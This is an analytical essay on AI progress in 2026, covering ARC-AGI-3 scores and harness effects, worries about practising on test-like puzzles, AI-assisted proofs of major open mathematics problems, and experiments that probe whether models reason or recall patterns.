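ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so if the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. This penalises systems that try everything. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten players. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the human on each, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/21 × ¼, or about 7%, although it has finished half the levels. A more recent version of the formula, given in *Schema* (2026), raises the maximum score for a level to 1.15, so a fast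 level can make up for a slow one but not for an unfinished one.

The launch announcement from ARC Prize (2026) put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. These figures are on different scales, because the 100% means that people solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the formula used for AI. That formula counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for as long as its developer is willing to pay.

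### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on ARC-AGI-3 of the four models that The Decoder lists, at 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, which was no real improvement. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of these two models' games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a move did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* also describes models mistaking new games for familiar ones such as Breakout, which is pattern recognition in cveres's sense.

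The scores then rose quickly. The table separates scores from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, from scores with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
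| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, but does not name the harness. Faisal (2026) reports the test conditions in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, ARC Prize's figures match the scores Faisal attributes to the adapter, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

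The 4 December results also cover a competition for systems that run without internet access. Yi-Chia Chen's team, Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Chen's system used open-source AI, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, and three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. The best performance is therefore not limited to a few companies' largest models.

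The way models play has changed too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the board. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is the use of symbols that cveres thought networks lacked, and nobody had built these particular symbols into the models.

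### What a model remembers between moves

The gap between the two harnesses makes it unclear how much of the score is due to the model. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. These changes roughly tripled the score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize measured the official score of 7.8% on hidden games, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38.3%, although people often compare the two.

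Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction is sensible. A person who had to forget their thoughts after each move would also play badly, and letting a model remember its thoughts gives it no hints about the puzzles, whereas a custom harness can contain many. With a harness built by hand for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

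Some of the early failures may have come from trouble reading the board. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the official test, cleared every level. The text versions lost some of the spatial logic, and finishing a level is easier than finishing it efficiently. Still, the March scores probably understated the models' ability to discover rules. Part of the later rise would then reflect better perception and memory. Neither can explain all of it, since standard-harness scores went from under 1% to 81.2% in eight months.

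### Practice for the test

A more serious objection is that companies may train their models on puzzles of the same type. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Such training doesn't require the secret puzzles. A model can generate millions of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the correct ones, until most new puzzles resemble something it has practised.

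Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours on one graphics card. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Since a network trained only on ARC puzzles can do this well on ARC-AGI-1, a high score on that test is no longer good evidence of general ability.

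Success on one version is also a poor predictor of success on the next. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively. Memory settings might explain part of these gaps, but a general ability to find hidden rules should have carried over better.

The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 55 hidden games, so models can't have memorised them. Models could still have practised on thousands of imitations, though, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data to check. The 25 public games are less reliable evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that recent models may have seen those games in training and could recognise them even without their names.

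### Smaller gains on Witness

One way to check for such practice is to test models on different games. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When the player submits an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule, and the player has to work out why. Each model played 17 private games of 20 levels five times, for a total of 1,700 levels including repeats. The models could not run code.

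None of the 18 models solved more than 24% of the levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% and GPT-6 Astra 23%. The same two models differed far more on ARC-AGI-3, where they scored 7.8% and 62.7%. This could mean that most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice for that particular test.

Other figures from the same experiment make that less convincing. A run ended at the first level the model failed, so a model that failed a hard early level never reached the later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of its 85 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 10. GPT-6 Astra scored 11.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.4 on a measure that combines efficiency with progress through all 20 levels. The improvement carries over to another kind of puzzle, but absolute performance is still poor. Ning and colleagues had not tested November's models.

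They also told the models the rules. On eight public games, Claude Opus 5's efficiency score over the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved all five levels in all 40 runs. Its main difficulty had been finding the rules, since it applied them almost perfectly once it knew them. This is close to the test that cveres's Python example calls for, in which a model reads a new rule and must apply it to new cases. Four of the eight games used rules from a commercial video game that the model may have known, but the other four used newly generated ones. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a network can follow only rules it has learned from examples. A much smaller open model improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 with the same help, so not all language models have this ability.

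Ning and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train this smaller model on 22 other path games. Its score on the private games, whose rules did not appear in the training, rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and its scores on four outside tests of discovery rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points. So practice on a format can teach a model skills that apply beyond that format, and the usual contrast between "real" ability and training for the test is too sharp. However, the gains were small, and an even smaller model did not improve.

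### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can also reach the right answer using a rule the designer didn't intend. Suppose that in every example the largest shape turns red, and it also happens to be the leftmost. The rule "colour the leftmost shape red" then fits all the examples and may also fit the test grid. In 2025 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether AI models used such shortcuts on simple ARC-style puzzles, each built around a concept such as inside and outside. They asked the models to state the rule as well as give the answer. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but the rules they stated relied on surface features far more often than people's did.

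This finding weakens the evidence from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where only the final grid counts. It applies less to interactive games, because a player who has the wrong rule usually gets stuck when a later level uses the mechanics differently. Witness's designers listed plausible wrong rules in advance and made sure that at least one level would defeat each. The models Mitchell tested are more than a year old. Accuracy alone cannot show whether shortcuts are still common, so researchers would have to repeat the study with current models to find out.

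### A program with no neural network

AlexNot, by contrast, is purely symbolic, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid, on the principle that a short description that fits all the examples has probably captured the rule. It saves promising programs, varies them and tries again, while hand-written routines for core knowledge direct the search.

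AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. This is respectable, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC's score and the combined score may not come from exactly the same puzzles, but the increase suggests that AlexNot solved some that NVARC missed.

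In the wider dispute over hybrids, this modestly supports those who want explicit symbols. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and their combined system scored far below the year's winner. But Faisal credits the progress in 2026 to both symbolic reasoning and systems that adapt to each puzzle as they solve it, so the winning score does not show that networks alone are enough.

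### Generalisation, and a test for the rest

As late as March 2026, the foundation explained AI's successes much as cveres had. It argued in a report that reasoning models work where they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and that they adapt poorly elsewhere. By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning hidden games in fewer moves than most people. If getting past pattern recognition means only succeeding on problems that differ from the training examples, AI has done so, and cveres's forecast was wrong on this point.

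The evidence only partly supports those who believe in scale. According to the foundation's report, language models that answer without a chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release. More next-word training was not enough even for these oldest puzzles, and the breakthrough came when models learned to reason before answering.

It is still unclear how different a problem can be before the models fail. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a grid, a few keys, fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize gives this narrow scope as a reason not to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for doing so was lacking, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. Efficiency in moves is also only part of Chollet's definition. The 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the model played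 each hidden game once, and the formula does not account for how much practice the model had before its first move.

A better test would use games in a format that nobody had published when the company finished training its model. People and models would see the board in an equally convenient form and keep their memories between moves. On some levels, the likely shortcuts would fail, and players would have to state the rules they had found. Researchers could also train two copies of an open model, one with puzzle games and one without, to measure the effect of practice. If both did about equally well in the new format, practice on puzzles could not explain their success. If only the copy with practice succeeded, companies could still buy that ability by paying for practice, but they might have to pay again for each new kind of problem.

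## Has AI produced new mathematics or recombined the old?

Nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody has the answer. This makes open problems in mathematics a stricter test than the ARC games, where a model may have practised on thousands of imitations. The answers are also unusually easy to check, because mathematicians can read a proof line by line or write it in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Lean's checker is a symbol system, in cveres's terms. It applies its rules literally, whereas language models are statistical, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

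The test is limited because, although the solution cannot be in the training data, the methods that lead to it may all be there. A problem may also be open only because hardly anyone has worked on it, so Epoch AI ranks its collection of open problems for testing AI by significance, with the help of mathematicians (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He celebrated this as an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI provided stronger evidence later that year by solving several problems that whole fields had failed to solve for decades.

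### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance within the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, most points have eight others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the step can go in eight directions.

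| Distance in the grid | Neighbours of each point | Unit pairs per point after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 2 |
| √5 | 8 | about 4 |
| √65, where 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 | about 8 |
| √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | about 16 |

Each additional prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But these primes get larger and the distances longer, so the grid has to grow quickly to fit them. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most mathematicians agreed for almost 80 years.

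On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, grows too slowly to be visible in a drawing, reaching 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

The model's main idea was to change the number system. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and such factorisations give the points their extra neighbours. Erdős used more and more primes within this one system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

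Each number system corresponds to a regular grid in a space with f complex coordinates, and f grows from one system to the next. The proof takes the grid points inside a box and maps them to the plane by keeping one coordinate of each. If every coordinate of the difference between two grid points has length 1, the resulting points in the plane are one unit apart. For some constants A and B, there are at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs one unit apart. If B is larger than A, the number of these pairs is at least about the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is above 1 and does not depend on f. For example, with A = 10 and B = 11, the power would be about 1.04. Theorems already known in number theory guarantee that suitable number systems exist.

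OpenAI gave this problem, as part of a collection of Erdős problems, to a general-purpose model with no software to guide it through proof strategies. The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation using Codex. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version that needs only one prime, 101. According to Bubeck, the search didn't use a proof checker. He told Quanta Magazine that people don't use Lean when they reason either. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later Lean version of 14,831 lines, which takes two earlier theorems as given.

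Sawin explains in the companion paper why experts could easily miss the idea. Replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size and failed. He had also thought of using larger and larger systems, but this looked "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

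### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers up to a million. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, which is 130 too high. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which became the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the conjecture is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

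On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions.

Their argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3, because its derivative is also zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 50 times at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions.

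Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it is hard to find anything like a repeated zero among them. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves as one repetition. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

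Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the right version of the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits he has not mastered all the mathematics involved. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done the work without his guidance. Claude had tried in August without Alpöge's plan and got only a related result, which Anthropic published. But Anthropic's models improved between August and November, so the earlier failure does not show how much Alpöge contributed.

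Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. The unit distance result meets this standard, while the Riemann proof probably does not. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the partnership as a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. The volunteers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, therefore compared the statement with the version that experts had already vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independently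 written checkers had accepted it.

Claude had probably started on the Lean version before the search was over. In September it took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a project of 13 million lines, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. At that rate, the 17 million lines here would take about two weeks, but Alpöge released everything four days after the last mathematical step in his timeline, dated 16 November.

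### An operator with no invariant subspace

Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns operators, which turn vectors into vectors while preserving addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space about a vertical axis is one example. It maps the axis and the horizontal plane each onto itself, so both are invariant subspaces. With complex numbers and any finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has such a subspace.

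This is much harder to settle in infinitely many dimensions. One example uses endless lists of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total, and an operator that puts a zero at the front, so that (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …). No single direction maps onto itself, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on these lists, meaning one that cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

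The problem dates from the mid-20th century. Per Enflo and Charles Read later built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but not on this one. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* describes a 13-page paper from 2023 on the remaining case. In it, Enflo claimed to prove that an invariant subspace always exists, whereas Claude's construction gives the opposite answer.

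Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that Claude's operator is built from a series of increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces. The construction uses nilpotent operators, which send every vector to zero when applied enough times. These operators have many invariant subspaces, so the difficulty is to join the pieces, with small adjustments, so that none of those subspaces remains invariant in the limit.

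### Hundreds of solved problems

AI has produced many more results than the three famous ones, which on their own could be exceptions. Between September and late November, people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems, many of them unsolved for decades, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The total does not show how hard each problem was, and one argument may have settled several related problems.

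One possible explanation is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This task suits machines because a system can try many candidates and needs only one that works. The unit distance and invariant subspace results are both counterexamples, but the Riemann proof is not.

The proof that VP differs from VNP is not a counterexample either. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. There is a shortcut for the determinant, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is none for the permanent. To prove this, Claude had to rule out every possible shortcut, so finding a single example would not have been enough.

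### Known methods or new theory?

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It says AI shows real creativity in combining ideas, but finds no case in which AI developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem. The essay predicts that this will change, probably soon.

The unit distance proof fits this description. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to earlier papers, and number theorists had used similar sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. Melanie Matchett Wood, who contributed to the companion paper, thinks its nine contributors would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some support for her view, because its system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro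 and working without internet access, arrived at the same central design in 15 rounds. The model was in use before OpenAI announced its result, so it could not have learned the solution in training, though the people running the system knew that the conjecture was false. If two systems could find the idea separately, it could probably be derived from existing knowledge.

Arul Shankar, another contributor, reads the same proof differently and credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Shankar and Wood essentially agree that the ingredients were available but nobody had put them together.

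The Riemann hypothesis should have been a better test, because many mathematicians expected it to require new theory. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI and guessed that people and machines might make further progress around 2050. Zador concludes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used software to map the fields the proof draws on, and compares the proof's approach to a chess computer's search.

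Mathematicians are more cautious. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times, thought OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things people had toyed with. The November proof seemed to him, at first glance, to use "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of that proof is new theory.

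Mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the proof contains new mathematics or recombines the old, because nobody has a readable version of the whole argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. As of 22 November, the guide still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove outright. Marcus complains that the proof has 250,000 pages and has so far produced no general lessons. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said the page count was a joke, but the complaint about lessons is fair for now. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version on 25 November.

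The later proofs make part of the August essay out of date. AI's successes now include problems that experts did not consider low-hanging fruit, and some are neither counterexamples nor obvious applications of one known method. Nobody has yet shown that any of these successes created a new theory. Even if the Riemann proof only recombines existing mathematics, it may be the new connection that Tao described. The essay's distinction would then matter less than it seemed to in August.

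### How much of human proof is recombination?

Most published proofs by people also combine methods invented by others. Alpöge found a use for Stepanov's technique elsewhere, and mathematicians would still call the result new even though he did not invent the technique. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, lists well-known problems that people solved with a short, clever argument, including the sensitivity conjecture. He thinks that such cases are rare and that specialisation may have hidden others. If a person had written the unit distance paper, Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

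Gowers also proposes a way to measure the difference, based on the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. The list for a related 2010s theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which brought surprising tools into geometry, would be quite a bit longer.

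On this measure, people and machines differ in degree. Trying a thousand times as many hints adds only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The cost of progress through search alone would therefore rise steeply, unless the models also get better at guessing which hints are worth trying. Gowers saw no clear sign that AI searches less efficiently than people, and he did not expect progress to level off soon.

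Alpöge supplied some of the hints for the Riemann proof, including the simplified setting to imitate, and Claude supplied others, such as the length of the chain. Alessandro Masullo has spent almost 12 years on a different approach without using AI, and if his proof holds up, mathematicians may soon be able to compare how much new theory each proof needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts Masullo's manuscript at 940 pages and notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

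Building a theory is different from proving a given statement. For example, nobody could subtract three from two until someone invented negative numbers, and the value of that concept became clear only through use. Most mathematicians rarely do anything on that scale, so a lack of new theories separates AI from the best human researchers but not from typical ones. Gowers expects AI to reach a high level at building theories soon, too.

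Even recombination on this scale is a problem for cveres, who predicted that deep learning would go on struggling with creativity. The natural test of that prediction was whether a model could solve a hard problem with a new idea, and the unit distance model did so with no symbolic checker to correct its steps. A defender of cveres could say that the model imitated the form of many earlier proofs and happened to produce a valid one. This is hard to believe because the proof is a single long argument in which one wrong step could have ruined the result. It is easier to believe if there were many failed attempts on other problems, and Wood points out that the published successes do not show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong.

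### Why mathematics may be a special case

Kambhampati, who explains the models' successes as approximate retrieval, expects them to do best where somebody can check the answers. He calls the present "wondrous times" and does not dispute the unit distance proof. He questions how the models get their results, partly because of experiments in which misleading reasoning text did not make the answers worse.

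The results of 2026 fit this expectation. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding ten results that it published in August at about $2,000, or $200 each, at the prices customers paid for its Sol model. Mowshowitz quotes this figure in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The figure excludes the cost of training the model and of the people who prepared the manuscripts. With costs this low, a company can afford many failed attempts for every success, as long as it can tell which attempts succeeded.

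But a checker doesn't explain how a model arrives at the idea for a proof, only how people recognise a good one and how developers train for it. If correct proofs are extremely rare among the possible ones, random guessing would almost never produce one, so the model's guesses must already be far better than chance. Whether to call that retrieval or reasoning depends on what happens inside the network.

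LeCun said in Seoul in October that language models do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is far less predictable (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, he contrasted such feats with AI's difficulties in learning to drive, according to NDTV (2026).

Mathematics is predictable in the sense that fixed rules determine which steps are valid, but it can be hard to predict which valid steps will lead to a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has been open for 167 years. LeCun's explanation is more convincing as a warning that success at mathematics is weak evidence that a model can do work where the rules are unknown or the data are noisy, such as running a company.

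If AI's success depends on quick checks, as in Kambhampati's account, AI should remain much weaker at building theories than at proving theorems. A checker can confirm in hours that a proof is valid, but no program can confirm that a new definition will be fruitful, and mathematicians may need years to find out. A theory invented by AI that mathematicians adopted for their own work would count heavily against Kambhampati's account.

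## What experiments show about how models reach their answers

A model can reach a correct answer by following a general procedure or by relying on the problem's resemblance to others from its training, and the answer looks the same either way. Researchers try to tell which it did by altering the problem, altering the text the model writes before it answers, or examining the network's internal activity. Much of this work uses small or older models. As Quanta Magazine notes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private.

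### Five small kiwis

Someone who understands a word problem can solve it again with different names and numbers. At Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *GSM-Symbolic* to test 25 models on school arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did.

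Scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 points for one model, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Chance alone could produce a gap that large: if a model has an 85% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its best and worst scores on 50 such tests will typically differ by about 16 points. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, the drop from the original questions to the new ones was negligible.

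Another of their experiments, which is harder to explain away, added irrelevant remarks to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered every model's accuracy, in the worst case by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question first usually didn't help.

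School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so the models had probably learned to use every number in a problem. That is pattern recognition in cveres's sense. But no people took the test, and some might have subtracted the small kiwis too.

### Eight disks

Several of the same researchers then used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the Tufts robot study also used. In this version, the task is to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third.

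A short recipe solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. The solver moves all but the largest disk to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the others on top of it. The solver uses the same recipe to move each smaller stack, down to a single disk. A taller tower takes more moves, 31 for five disks and 255 for eight, but the method stays the same.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle nearly every time with five disks but almost always failed with eight. Its first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 50. The other reasoning models also failed once the puzzle had enough disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they could have written much more. Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models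 only had to follow it, but they still began to fail at about the same number of disks.

Occasional slips alone might cause a model that follows the recipe to fail like this. The table gives the chance of a flawless solution at two levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

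The right-hand column applies to a model that is nearly perfect with five disks. If its accuracy per move stayed the same, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four. Claude did worse than that, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the tower grew. This drop is easier to explain if the system has seen many short solutions and few long ones than if it applies one rule throughout.

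### Objections to the Apple puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, identifies a clear mistake in how Shojaee and colleagues scored another of their puzzles. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every failure against the models. The mistake doesn't explain all the failures, because the Claude model they tested also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

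Lawsen also argued that the models cut long answers short because of real or perceived length limits. By Lawsen's own figures, though, the length limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, well above the point of collapse. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model could reproduce this standard textbook exercise from memory.

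In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. It did far better on the river puzzle than the Apple results suggest, taking 100 pairs across without trouble when the boat held four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. These results support the Apple paper's conclusion about the disk puzzle but contradict much of what it concluded about the river puzzle, and they show that longer solutions are not always harder for a model.

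### Newer models on long problems

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the training quirk he blames for the Apple results. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) did revisit them in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, but tested six models older than GPT-5.5. They used nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty and had a program check every answer. All six models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth level, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, although cveres had said that deep learning could not even pose such problems. Skill at one puzzle did not carry over to another, so these models probably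 had no general method for all of them.

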